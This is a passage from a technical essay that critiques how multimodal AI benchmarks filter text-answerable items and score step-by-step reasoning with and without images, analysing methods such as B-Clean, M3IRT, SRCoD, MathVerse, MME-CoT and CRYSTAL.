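The overlap between the models' correct answers is further evidence for this. Without the images, GPT-5.1 got 456 of the MicroVQA items right, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 468 and Gemini 3 Pro got 335. If a fixed group of items could be answered without the image and the rest could not, the three models would mostly succeed on the same items, and up to 55% of the benchmark would survive filtering. If their correct answers were spread over the items independently, 21% would survive. The actual figure was 23%, very close to what independence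 predicts. Perhaps many MicroVQA questions let a model rule out an option or two and then guess, as in the parallel-lines problem. The models agreed more on the other two benchmarks. Independence would leave 14.5% of MMMU-Pro and 17.7% of MedXpertQA-MM, about 10 and 8 points less than B-Clean left.

GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA is even stranger, because the model can see the images and still scores below the 20% expected from random choice among five options.

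The way B-Clean selects items can lower a model's accuracy even when its ability to interpret the images hasn't changed. For example, a model that can't interpret microscope images at all might give the same answer to each question with or without the image, and be right on 20% of the full benchmark. B-Clean removes exactly the items that the model answers correctly without the image. The model's blind answers to the remaining items are all wrong, so it scores 0% if it repeats them when given the images.

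Real models repeat their blind answers only some of the time, so they should score above zero on items they can't read. GPT-5.1 got about 37 of the 240 items right, where random choice would get 48 on average. Random choice would get that few or fewer about 4% of the time, so the shortfall could be luck, but the selection of items would produce a shortfall even without bad luck.

Selection makes the remaining items harder in another way. Before cleaning, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA items correctly with the images, and about 604 of these were among the 802 that B-Clean removed. It had answered only 456 of those 802 blind, so it must have got at least 148 of the other 346 (43%) right with the image. On the surviving items, which it had also failed blind, it got only 15% right with the image. The two groups differ in that another model had answered the removed items blind. All three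 models failed the surviving items blind, so these probably include a disproportionate share of very hard questions and of questions with wrong answer keys, which B-Clean doesn't check for.

*MIRAGE* warns that the cleaned scores are only for comparing the three models that took part in the cleaning. Any other model would have an unfair advantage because it would keep its lucky blind answers. Even the comparison among the three isn't quite fair, because a model that repeats its blind answers more often loses more points.

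The study also reports that cleaning changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1, but by only 1.1 points, or about five questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.0 points ahead, or about ten questions. Both leads could easily be due to chance. The loss of GPT-5.1's 8.0-point lead on MMMU-Pro is a more substantial change, though the selection may have contributed to that too.

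A designer could avoid much of this by choosing items with one group of models and testing another, and by removing an item only after several correct blind answers. Brown and colleagues come close to the first approach because they used answer statistics, rather than the answers of the models they later tested, to choose which VSI-Bench questions to remove. Some of the effect would remain if different models tend to make the same wrong guesses.

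### Estimating how much each item needs its image

All these filters make a yes-or-no decision about each item. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, offers a more gradual alternative. It estimates the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

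Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly that probability rises with ability.

Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, adapt this to questions with images. Their method, M3IRT, has each model answer each item in four forms: with image and question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The answer options are present each time. A later method, SRCoD, from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, uses the same approach and states its formula more clearly. In slightly simplified notation it is

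P = σ(B + v·V + t·T + v·t·X)

The variable v is 1 if the model gets the image and 0 otherwise, and t is defined the same way for the question. B is the baseline with only the options, V is what the image adds, and T is what the question adds. X is the extra effect of having both, so it applies only when v and t are both 1. Each of these four terms has the form aθ − b, with its own model ability θ, item discrimination a, and item difficulty b.

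The parallel-lines problem shows why X is useful. Suppose its options are 40, 50, 130 and 140 degrees. With only the options, a model is right 25% of the time. With the question but no diagram, it can narrow the answer to 50 or 130 and is right half the time. With the diagram but no question, it may detect that the drawn angles are about 50 and 130 degrees, but it can't determine which is the answer, so it is again right half the time. Suppose that with both, it is right 95% of the time.

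These probabilities give B = −1.10, V = 1.10 and T = 1.10. If X were zero, having both the image and the question would give σ(1.10), or 75%. To reach 95%, X has to be about 1.85. A strict text-only filter would probably discard this item, even though the positive X means that the image and the question help more together than the sum of their separate effects.

M3IRT's term "cross-modal difficulty" can mislead because it enters the formula with the opposite sign, so a high value means that having both inputs makes the item much easier. The printed formula also reverses the sign of the abilities, so better vision would lower a model's chance of success. This must be a misprint, since the simpler version of the method in the same paper has the expected signs.

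Uebayashi and colleagues added bad items to MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench by swapping images or texts between questions. Using 24 models, they then tested whether their method, M3IRT, could choose a small, good subset. With 10% of the MMMU pool, M3IRT reproduced the original ranking of the models with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a random subset. Only 9% of the items it chose were bad, compared with 31% of the random ones. On MathVista, the correlations were closer, at 0.92 and 0.89. According to the paper, half the items in the pool were bad, but random subsets contained only about 30%, so either the pool's share was lower or the count leaves out some bad items.

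Reproducing the original ranking is also an odd goal for a method meant to correct it. If the original benchmark rewards text shortcuts, a subset without them should rank the models differently. The researchers saw this on a fourth dataset, where M3IRT picked fewer bad items than other methods but matched the original ranking less well. They suspect that the original questions included many bad items.

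M3IRT's ability estimates for individual models are hard to believe. On MMMU, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a very small model, has the highest estimated ability to combine image and text, at the maximum value of 4.0, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet has 0.0. On SEED-Bench, Gemini has 0.0 and Claude has the maximum. These estimates probably reflect how the method divides up a model's total score more than they reflect the model's abilities.

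### Four kinds of item, and the human check

SRCoD adds a second source of evidence, an estimate of how the useful information in an item is divided between image and text. It makes this estimate from the item's content and correct answer before looking at any model's answers, then corrects it using the answers of 14 models. The more confident the estimate, the more it influences the result. SRCoD then assigns each item to one of four groups. The examples come from Zhang, Zeng and colleagues.

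| Kind of item | Image and options are enough | Question and options are enough | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | The capital of Wyoming, next to a map with Wyoming highlighted |
| Visual-dominant | Yes | No | What kind of shoes a man is wearing |
| Textual-dominant | No | Yes | The colour of a sidewalk (gray) |
| Synergistic | No | No | Which numbered point on a graph of a nerve impulse shows the resting potential |

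SRCoD chooses the group by comparing the probabilities of a correct answer in the four forms. The "synergistic" score is the probability with both inputs minus the higher single-input probability, which is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 for the parallel-lines problem. The "redundant" score is the lower single-input probability minus the probability with only the options, which is 0.25 for the same problem. The other two scores are zero, so the item counts as synergistic.

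SRCoD then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, which makes the scores look more alike than they are. The parallel-lines problem is 32% synergistic and 26% redundant. Even an item that models always answer with both inputs and never otherwise would be only 48% synergistic. The shares show which group is largest, but not what percentage of an item depends on the image.

Both papers compare their results with people. For M3IRT, nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark in three forms. On SEED-Bench, people were somewhat more likely to benefit from having both inputs on items with high cross-modal difficulty, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was below 0.1 on MMMU and about −0.15 on MathVista. But even with both inputs, the workers got only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions right. People who can't solve a problem can't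 show which part of it is necessary, so only the SEED-Bench result is very informative.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues avoided this by first keeping only items that at least two of three annotators could solve in full. Five people then answered each item with the image and options, and five with the question and options. If at least three of the five were right, that input counted as sufficient. This gave 1,000 labelled items from each of ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench.

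SRCoD chose the same label as the annotators for 61.3% of the items on average, compared with 55.8% for M3IRT, 41.5% for a direct comparison of the models' accuracies, and 25% expected by chance. SRCoD is also more robust than the other methods when only four or six models supply the answers. But its labels differ from the annotators' on almost four items in ten, which is too many for a designer to discard items based on SRCoD alone.

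Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. If five people guess among four options, at least three of them are right about 10% of the time. With two options, as in some ScienceQA items, this happens half the time. A two-option item that needs both inputs would then have only a one-in-four chance of being labeled "synergistic". The labels also depend on what the annotators know. An annotator who doesn't know some biochemistry will need the figure for a question that a language model can answer from the text.

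SRCoD's labels do predict how models left out of the fitting behave. When Zhang, Zeng and colleagues left out all models of one family, that family's accuracy on the items labelled synergistic was still 11 to 23 points higher with both inputs than with the better single input.

SRCoD's prompts probably make items look more dependent on their images than they are. The text-only prompt includes a statement that no image is available, much like the instruction that lowered GPT-5.1's blind accuracy. It also requires the model to answer with only an option letter, which leaves no room to reason first. Models that later take the benchmark may get neither instruction.

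### Images that give the answer away

The visual-dominant items allow a shortcut that no text-only inspector can detect. If a picture shows a man in black leather boots and the options are four kinds of footwear, a model can match the picture to an option without reading the question.

*Multi-Modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such items in 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. It kept each item's image and options but replaced the question with one from another item. It also tested the right question with a random image, and a version in which both were wrong. Three open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters answered by majority vote. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

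| Benchmark | Both correct | Wrong question | Wrong image | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (English) | 84 | 72 | 37 | 31 |
| SEED-Bench | 75 | 50 | 37 | 30 |
| MMStar | 50 | 34 | 23 | 24 |

On MMBench, models given the right image with the wrong question scored only 12 points lower than with both right, and 41 points higher than with both wrong. On MMStar, the right question with the wrong image gave no improvement over having both wrong (23% compared with 24%), so the blind filter had worked for these models. But the right image with the wrong question raised scores by 10 points. Stronger models also choose answers that fit the image but not the question. When one question asked for the temperature of the air on a cold, rainy day, with the options salty, sour, sweet and none, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose "sour", which fitted the picture.

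Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to remove text shortcuts have unintentionally strengthened image shortcuts. Their results show that benchmarks designed to prevent text shortcuts can be partly answerable from the image alone, but they don't show that removing text shortcuts caused this. MMStar took many of its items from MMBench and SEED-Bench, where the image alone added 41 and 20 points, respectively. It more likely inherited the problem than created it, and its selection of items seems to have reduced it. The effect is also weak on MMMU-Pro, where accuracy was 18% with the right image and the wrong question, and 14% when both were wrong.

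A model that uses this shortcut still relies on the image, so its score provides some evidence of recognition, but little evidence of reasoning, because the model can pick the option that matches what stands out in the picture without solving the problem.

Only four of the 23 benchmarks had neither shortcut overall. One of these, based on COCO photographs, was still weak on questions about where objects are. The models scored 54% on them with the wrong image and 32% with both the image and the question wrong. Two of the others, POPE and MME, pair each image with one question whose answer is "yes" and another whose answer is "no", so a model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. VQA v2 and HC-M3D instead use pairs that keep the question and change the image. A benchmark with two images and two questions, where changing either one changes the answer, would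 block both shortcuts without relying on any inspector.

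## How steps are scored, and how much of the score a blind model earns

The filters described so far check only final answers. On a step-level benchmark, a model that gets the answer wrong can still earn marks for its steps, and it may be able to write some of those steps without the image. A benchmark with a blind accuracy near zero can therefore still have a high blind step score, which is the step score of solutions a model writes without the image.

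### How MathVerse turns a solution into a score

MathVerse scores a solution in two stages. First, the text-only GPT-4 lists the solution's key steps, such as calculations, inferences and statements about the figure. Zhang and colleagues withhold the question, the diagram and the correct answer to keep it from solving the problem itself. They also don't give it a list of expected steps, since a problem can have several good solutions.

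GPT-4V then gets the steps together with the question, the diagram and the correct answer. It marks each step 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and marks the final answer the same way. The total is

Score = 0.7 × (mean of the step marks) + 0.3 × (mark for the final answer)

Suppose that in the parallel-lines problem the two angles lie between the parallels on the same side of c, so that the answer is 130 degrees. A model misreads their positions and writes:

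1. Angle 1 is 50 degrees.
2. Angles 1 and 2 are in corresponding positions.
3. When two lines are parallel, corresponding angles are equal.

The model concludes that angle 2 is 50 degrees. Step 1 repeats the given value and step 3 is a true rule, so two of the three steps are correct. The score is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.47, even though the model was wrong about the only thing it needed the image for.

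The score may instead be 0.35. Zhang and colleagues write that the key steps include the final answer, but their formula also scores the answer separately. If the answer counts in both places, only two of four steps are correct, so the score is 0.7 × 2/4 = 0.35.

The score depends heavily on which sentences GPT-4 lists as steps. If it leaves out step 1 as trivial, the score falls from 0.47 to 0.35. But GPT-4 isn't given the question, so it can't identify step 1 as a copy of it. If the model being scored adds another true but useless statement, such as that angles on a straight line add up to 180 degrees, the score rises to 0.53. A model that writes only "50" scores 0, because the step mark for a bare answer is the same as the answer mark, which is 0 here.

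A model without the diagram can score well under these rules. If it guesses between the two positions and is right half the time, its average score is (1 + 0.47) / 2, or about 0.73, though its accuracy is only 50%. It could also write that angle 2 is 130 degrees if the angles are on the same side and 50 degrees if they are corresponding angles, and that it can't tell which. All of these steps are true, so the solution earns 0.70 without giving an answer.

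### Step scores with and without the diagram

The table compares MathVerse's Text-dominant version, which has the full text and the diagram, with its Text-only version, which has the same text but no diagram. All values are percentages. The last column is the mean step mark, calculated from the other two columns by assuming that the answer mark in the formula equals the model's accuracy.

| Model | Step score, with → without diagram | Accuracy, with → without | Mean step mark, with → without |
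|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 63.1 → 60.3 | 54.7 → 48.7 | 66.7 → 65.3 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42.8 → 47.9 | 30.7 → 28.9 | 48.0 → 56.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.8 → 44.5 | 26.3 → 27.3 | 45.6 → 51.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 36.9 → 42.5 | 22.3 → 16.5 | 43.2 → 53.6 |
| SPHINX-MoE | 33.3 → 40.7 | 22.2 → 18.3 | 38.1 → 50.3 |

Without the diagram, Qwen-VL-Max, InternLM-XComposer2 and SPHINX-MoE wrote a larger share of correct steps but reached fewer correct answers. Qwen-VL-Max solved only about 14 fewer of the 788 problems, which could be chance, but InternLM-XComposer2 solved about 46 fewer. GPT-4V's accuracy fell by 6.0 points without the diagram, while its mean step mark fell by only 1.4 points.

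Misread diagrams are one likely reason. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-Pro solves a problem from the text alone but misreads the diagram when it is included. A model without a diagram can only repeat the text's description, which is correct. Solution length may matter too. Sun and colleagues found that many models skip their working when the input is an image, and MathVerse doesn't report how many steps each solution had.

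A high blind score on the full-text version is unsurprising because the text is meant to contain everything in the diagram. The blind score on the Text-lite version is more informative because the solver needs the diagram to see how the figure is laid out.

| Model | Diagram | Step score on Text-lite | Accuracy on Text-lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | yes | 56.6 | 41.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | yes | 37.7 | 26.1 |
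| Gemini-Pro | yes | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | no | 40.7 | 20.7 |
| ChatGPT | no | 38.5 | 18.9 |

GPT-4 without the diagram has half the accuracy of GPT-4V with it, but 72% of the step score. The comparison is rough because these are different models. When both get the full text and no diagram, GPT-4's step score is about 5% higher than GPT-4V's and its accuracy about 5% lower. Correcting for this changes the shares to 68% of the step score and 52% of the accuracy, so most of the gap between them remains.

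The choice of measure also changes the ranking. Both text-only models have higher step scores but lower accuracy than Qwen-VL-Max and Gemini-Pro, which had the diagrams. On step scores alone, the text-only ChatGPT would seem slightly better at these visual problems than Qwen-VL-Max.

Step scores are mostly well above accuracies, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that their method finds many correct steps in solutions with wrong answers. It does, but on Text-lite the difference is 20.0 points for the blind GPT-4 and only 15.2 for GPT-4V, so the extra credit can't come mainly from reading the diagram.

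Step scores also have no clear baseline. MathVerse gives a chance level for accuracy but not for step scores, and there is no obvious way to calculate one, because a model that can't solve a problem may still write true sentences about it.

### Marking steps against a reference solution

MathVerse gives its judge the correct answer but not a written solution. Yao and colleagues argue that such a judge is unreliable on problems it can't solve itself, so MMReason gives its judge, GPT-4o, both. GPT-4o splits the model's response into steps and labels each one correct, incorrect or unverifiable. A step is unverifiable if GPT-4o can't assess it even with the written solution, for example because the model solved the problem in a different way.

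A correct step gets 1, the other two labels get 0.5 and 0, and the step score is the average of these values. Yao and colleagues print the values in the opposite order, with 0 for a correct step. This must be a mistake, because they treat high scores as good and the strongest models score highest.

The reference solution makes little difference to the score of the misread parallel-lines solution. The judge can mark step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect. It may call the rule about corresponding angles correct or unverifiable, because the reference uses the rule for angles on the same side instead. The three steps then average 0.67 or 0.50, respectively.

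Yao and colleagues tested 13 models. The table shows the four with the highest accuracy and the one with the lowest.

| Model | Final answers correct (%) | Step score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7 | 42.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.1 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 9.6 | 7.9 |

The top four models are within one point of each other on final answers but 14 points apart on steps. Yao and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are better at long chains of reasoning. They may be right, but the two columns cover different questions. Accuracy is measured on all 1,384 questions, and steps are scored only on the newly collected questions that have reference solutions. On the new questions, which are harder, GPT-4o answered 21.8% correctly and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 18.5%, a slightly wider gap than on the full set.

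Giving half a mark for each unverifiable statement is generous to vague answers. A response made up entirely of unverifiable statements would score 50%, more than any of the 13 models did. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score of 7.9% shows that the judge doesn't give credit for every true sentence. Copying a few facts from the question would probably earn more than 7.9% under MathVerse's rules.

MMReason reports final-answer accuracy without the images, but not step scores. Those scores would be unusually easy to interpret. After filtering, GPT-4o answered only 0.78% of the questions correctly without images, so almost none of its blind step score could come from solutions that reached the right answer. If it scored, say, 25% on steps without the images, about 60% of its 42.1% step score with images would be available to a model that can't see the images and can't solve the problems.

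### Separate marks for seeing and inferring

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) separates perception from inference. The benchmark has 837 reasoning questions from mathematics, science, logic and everyday scenes, among other areas. Annotators, helped by GPT-4o, listed the key steps needed to reach each answer. These steps include 2,667 conclusions, counting the final answers, and 1,198 statements about the image. If a question can be solved in several ways, they listed the steps for each, and a response is compared with the closest solution.

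GPT-4o then calculates the response's recall and precision. Recall is the share of the key steps that appear in the response. Precision is the share of the response's own steps that are correct, leaving out background information. To calculate it, GPT-4o first sorts the steps into image descriptions, inferences and background information, which includes general knowledge and anything taken from the question. The overall step score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

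Under this scoring, the misread parallel-lines solution has an F1 of zero, compared with 0.47 in MathVerse. The given value and the rule don't count because they are background, which leaves only the wrong position and the wrong answer. The solution has none of the key steps, which would be that the angles are on the same side, that they add up to 180 degrees, and that angle 2 is 130 degrees. A blind model that guesses the position would average an F1 of 0.5, the same as its accuracy.

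In longer problems, a blind model could still include some key steps, but MME-CoT's main results don't show how many because all the models had the images. A run without images would be especially useful because MME-CoT measures recall separately for key statements about the image and key conclusions. With the images, GPT-4o's responses contained 64.3% of the key image statements and 49.9% of the key conclusions, and all 14 models had higher recall for the image statements.

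This could mean that the models see what matters but fail to reason from it. But Jiang and colleagues also observed that models often describe images exhaustively, including irrelevant details, and a long enough description will include the key detail. Some details are also easy to guess from the question, as the invented images in *MIRAGE* suggest. If GPT-4o still produced 40% of the key image statements without the images, most of its 64.3% would be weak evidence that it perceives the images.

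The precision values for the two kinds of step are harder to use. GPT-4o's overall precision is 85.4%, higher than its precision for either image descriptions (73.3%) or inferences (81.4%). This is impossible if the three values cover the same steps and responses. Perhaps a response with no steps of one kind counts as zero for that kind.

A benchmark that grades steps has to ask models for them, which can lower accuracy on perception questions. MME-CoT includes 293 of these questions, which need little or no reasoning. Of the nine models that gave direct answers when told to, seven were less accurate on the perception questions when they had to reason step by step. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 75.4% to 68.9%, while GPT-4o lost only 1.0 point. A step-level benchmark may therefore slightly underestimate some models' perception.

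### Matching steps by similarity

CRYSTAL uses a sentence encoder rather than a judge to compare each of the model's steps with each reference step. The encoder is a network that turns each step into a vector. Two steps can match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.35, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Each step can be matched only once. Precision is the share of the model's steps with a match, recall is the share of the reference steps with a match, and the main score is again F1.

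This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but similar sentences can contradict each other. "Angles 1 and 2 are in corresponding positions" and "Angles 1 and 2 lie between the parallels on the same side" are about the same thing and share several words. An encoder could easily score their similarity above 0.35, and then a model that misread the diagram would lose no points.

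Barrios and Jin compared the encoder's decisions with a human annotator's on 100 pairs of steps and report 84% agreement. The encoder matched 53 of the pairs, and the annotator rejected 16 of those matches, or 30%. The other 47 pairs fell below the threshold, and the encoder missed no real matches among them. They emphasise that the encoder made no false matches below the threshold, but it makes no matches there at all. The sample contained more borderline pairs than usual, so the share of false matches in normal use may be lower.

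Barrios and Jin tried four encoders and kept the one that gave models the highest average F1, 0.520 compared with 0.471 to 0.479 for the others. That encoder may just count looser matches as correct, so the higher score doesn't show that its matches are more accurate. The models did rank in the same order with all four encoders.

The results for 20 models suggest that matching rewards staying on the topic:

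| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 17.1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.7 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 5.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.7 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 3.9 |

LLaVA-v1.6-7B gets three quarters of the questions wrong, yet 96% of its steps match a reference step. Gemma3-4B has half GPT-5's accuracy but a slightly higher F1. Barrios and Jin see these results as evidence that accuracy and good reasoning are different things.

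But a weak model can also earn a high F1 by writing sentences that merely resemble the reference steps. *MM-CoT* (2025) reports that fluent explanations often hide weak visual grounding, and this kind of matching rewards fluent sentences on the right topic.

Barrios and Jin also find that precision is well above recall in 19 of the 20 models, a pattern they call cherry-picking. Most of this gap comes from the length of the answers. GPT-5 wrote 5.3 steps per question and the references have 11.6, so even if every step matched, it could cover only about 46% of the reference steps. The prompts help explain the difference in length. One of the prompts used to produce the references includes the line "15-20 items is typical", while the tested models were told to write enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler".

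A second version of the score lowers F1 if the matched steps are in a different order from the reference. It uses the largest share of matched steps that are in the reference order, which is 0.56 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini has about seven matched steps per question, and seven steps in random order would average about 0.50. Barrios and Jin conclude that models can't organise their reasoning, but GPT-5-mini is unlikely to write its solutions in nearly random order. More probably, many of the matches are loose, or the order of the reference steps is partly arbitrary because they come from four different models.

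Training can also raise F1 far more than accuracy. Barrios and Jin trained InternVL3.5-4B with a reward for correct answers and for steps that match references from the same four models. Its F1 on CRYSTAL rose from 0.432 to 0.833, higher than any of the 20 models scored, while its accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.8%, still 12 points below GPT-5's. Some of the gain in F1 must come from learning to write steps like those in the references.

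CRYSTAL's main results don't include a run without images, although 2,017 of its 6,372 questions come from ScienceQA, where text-only models could answer more than half of the items. Such a run would show how much F1 a model gets for writing on the right topic. An even simpler check would match each solution against the reference steps of a different question about a similar picture. The resulting F1 would be a floor for scores, which the benchmark currently lacks.

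### Finding the first wrong step

In *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and Zhao (2025) avoid grading free text by giving the model a solution to check. They collected 1,027 visual puzzles from Chinese civil service exams, such as choosing the next figure in a series, and had OpenAI's o3 write out the published solutions step by step. For each puzzle, o3 then rewrote one step to contain an error and changed the later steps to follow from it. The model being tested sees the puzzle and the faulty solution and has to name the first wrong step.

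Solving the puzzles requires the images, because the question usually just asks which option fits. But the solution describes the figures in words, so a model can sometimes find the error without seeing them. In one puzzle, the correct steps state that the figures have 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 axes of symmetry. The faulty step then claims that the next figure only needs more than one axis, which a reader can tell doesn't follow from the alternating pattern without looking at the figures.

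In another puzzle, black circles divide the white ones into two regions in every figure. The faulty step gives the count as three, and the later steps use that count to look for a matching option. Nothing in the text reveals the error, so only someone who counts the regions in the figures can find it.

A run without the images would separate these two kinds of error, but the main results don't include one, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. Gemma 3-27B found the first error in 60.5% of the solutions, close to the 60.9% of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5. Yet it solved only 21.0% of the puzzles, which is no better than guessing among four options. Across all 23 models, the rank correlation between solving puzzles and finding errors was 0.32.

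Qian and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the tasks, since a model that finds errors starts from a nearly correct solution and doesn't have to discover the rule. They also argue that Gemma wasn't reacting to o3's writing style. Gemma's largest leads over o3, 21 to 31 points, were on logical errors such as premature conclusions, while o3 did better on missed visual cues (78% against 63%). This suggests that Gemma checks the content, but we would also expect this pattern from a model that mainly checks whether the text is consistent.

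Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit that pattern. It found 64.1% of the visual and spatial errors but only 47.9% of the logical ones. These categories still don't show which errors require the image, though. For example, one error classed as a missed visual cue is a step that proposes lining up edges even if their lengths differ slightly, which looks suspicious without any figure. The designers could give several models the faulty solutions without the images and separately report the errors those models find.

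### Giving some steps more weight

MathVerse weights all steps equally, so a copied value counts as much as the position of the angles. RPTS, the Reasoning Process Tree Score, instead arranges the steps of a solution in a tree and gives them different weights. If step 2 of the misread solution had a weight of 0.6 and the other two steps 0.2 each, the step mark would fall from 0.67 to 0.4, and the MathVerse score from 0.47 to 0.28.

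These weights are made up for the example, and they work because the heaviest step is the one that needs the diagram. A tree shows which steps depend on which, but not which ones need the image, and an important step can be a theorem or a calculation. Scoring the same model with and without the image would show whether the weights help. They do if they lower the blind scores much more than the scores with the image.

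### What a fair blind run needs

A blind run for step scores, like one for accuracy, needs the same model, an otherwise unchanged prompt and a separate count of refusals. The grading also has to stay the same, so a judge that sees the image in one run should see it in both. Reporting the number of steps also helps.

Comparing step marks with and without the image may be most informative for solutions with wrong answers, because those marks can't come from a lucky guess that makes a whole solution correct. If a model's wrong solutions earn about the same either way, we can learn almost nothing from the partial credit about what the model saw.

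MathVerse would need only a few more runs to measure how much of GPT-4V's step score depends on seeing the diagrams. In these runs, GPT-4V would get the Text-lite and Vision-intensive texts without their diagrams, and the marks for individual steps would show where the score drops.

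## Which steps of a solution need the image

MathVerse's rewriting and the blind filters are both meant to ensure that nobody can find the answer without the image. But an item can meet that condition even if only one step of its solution uses the image and every other step needs only the text.

The table labels the four steps of the parallel-lines solution for the five MathVerse versions that have a diagram.

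| Version | Step 1: given facts | Step 2: positions | Step 3: rule | Step 4: subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | text-only | text-only | text-only | text-only |
| Text-lite | text-only | image-reading | text-only | image-derived |
| Vision-intensive | image-reading | image-reading | text-only | image-derived |
| Vision-dominant | image-reading | image-reading | text-only | image-derived |
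| Vision-only | image-reading | image-reading | text-only | image-derived |

In the Vision-intensive version, step 1 requires reading from the diagram that the lines are parallel. In the Vision-dominant version, it requires reading the 50-degree angle, and in the Vision-only version, it requires both. No version puts the rule or the subtraction in the image, so at least half of the steps never need the image. A filter changes even less, because it keeps or discards an item without changing its solution.

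### A measure for single steps

We can define a step's visual dependence as the drop in its probability of being correct when the solver loses the image but keeps the question and all the earlier steps:

D(k) = P(step k correct | question, steps 1 to k−1, image) − P(step k correct | question, steps 1 to k−1)

This formula doesn't come from the literature, which mostly measures dependence for whole answers or single words. It applies the same idea to steps.

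Suppose a solver gets the Text-lite version for the diagram whose answer is 130. It reads the positions correctly 95% of the time with the diagram and guesses between two positions without it. It makes no other mistakes.

| Step | Correct with the image | Correct without the image | Visual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Given facts | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2. Positions | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
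| 3. Rule | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Subtraction | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The solver needs to keep the earlier steps, because if it had to start without the diagram, it would get step 4 wrong half the time and the subtraction would seem to depend on the image. Given a correct step 2, it can subtract without the diagram. A real solver might occasionally use the diagram to catch a slip, for instance by seeing that angle 2 is obtuse, so the dependence of an image-derived step is near zero rather than exactly zero.

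Without its image, this item loses 45 points, all on step 2. Averaged over the four steps, the loss is about 11 points. In a ten-step solution with one image-reading step, the average loss would be 4.5 points, which helps explain why blind models earn so much partial credit.

The labels depend on how a model divides its solution into steps. If it writes "the angles are on the same side, so angle 2 is 180 − 50 = 130", the subtraction is part of an image-reading step. If it subtracts without mentioning the angles' positions, the subtraction itself is the image-reading step, because no earlier step states those positions.

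A step that needs the image can also get a low value. A solver that can't read the diagram guesses the positions with or without it, so its visual dependence on step 2 is zero. The measure therefore requires solvers that usually get the step right when they have the image. It also requires the earlier steps to be correct. If step 2 wrongly puts the angles in corresponding positions, a solver with the diagram may notice and correct this in a later step, which will then appear to need the image.

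### Labels for the steps of search agents

The three types of step match the labels that Tian and colleagues gave to their search agents' reasoning. Their labelling model, Gemini 3 Flash, received each step with everything before it. The labels require this context because "the building is the town hall" is an image-reading step the first time an agent writes it and an image-derived step when the agent repeats it.

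The share of text-only steps rose steadily over a run, and 97.8% of image-reading steps came within the first five steps.

A label describes where the information in a step comes from, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have failed without the image. Tian and colleagues therefore also removed the images at different points in runs by open Qwen models and let the agents continue to the end. Removing the images from the second step onward lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 25.2 points when they were removed from the first step. Removal from the sixth step onward raised accuracy by one or two points on average.

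Unlike the formula above, this test removes the image for the rest of the run. This makes the result for later steps more convincing because it covers all of them together. But an average near zero can also result from some runs losing a correct answer while others gain one. The averages also include only runs that lasted long enough, so those for later steps describe a different and probably harder set of questions. Removing the images from the fifth step onward still did slight harm on the benchmarks with the most complex visual searches, but it already helped on the simpler ones.

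Tian and colleagues also measured how confident the models were in the words they generated. In the first two steps, the models were slightly more confident without the images, although removing the images reduced accuracy most in those steps. As with the invented images in *MIRAGE*, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it needed the image.

The researchers then built a system that keeps images out of the agent's main context. When the agent needs visual information, it opens a separate context with the relevant image, completes that subtask and returns a short written summary. Across seven benchmarks and five models, this raised average accuracy by 6.3 points over the standard approach and shortened the working context by 27.5%. The result fits the idea that most steps can work from text, but some of the gain may come from the shorter context, and the agent could still go back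 to an image at any time.

### Turning steps into questions

In an ordinary solution, a model chooses what to write next. Without the diagram, it may state a correct theorem instead of the positions of the angles, which would make the image seem unnecessary. Asking about a particular step avoids this problem.

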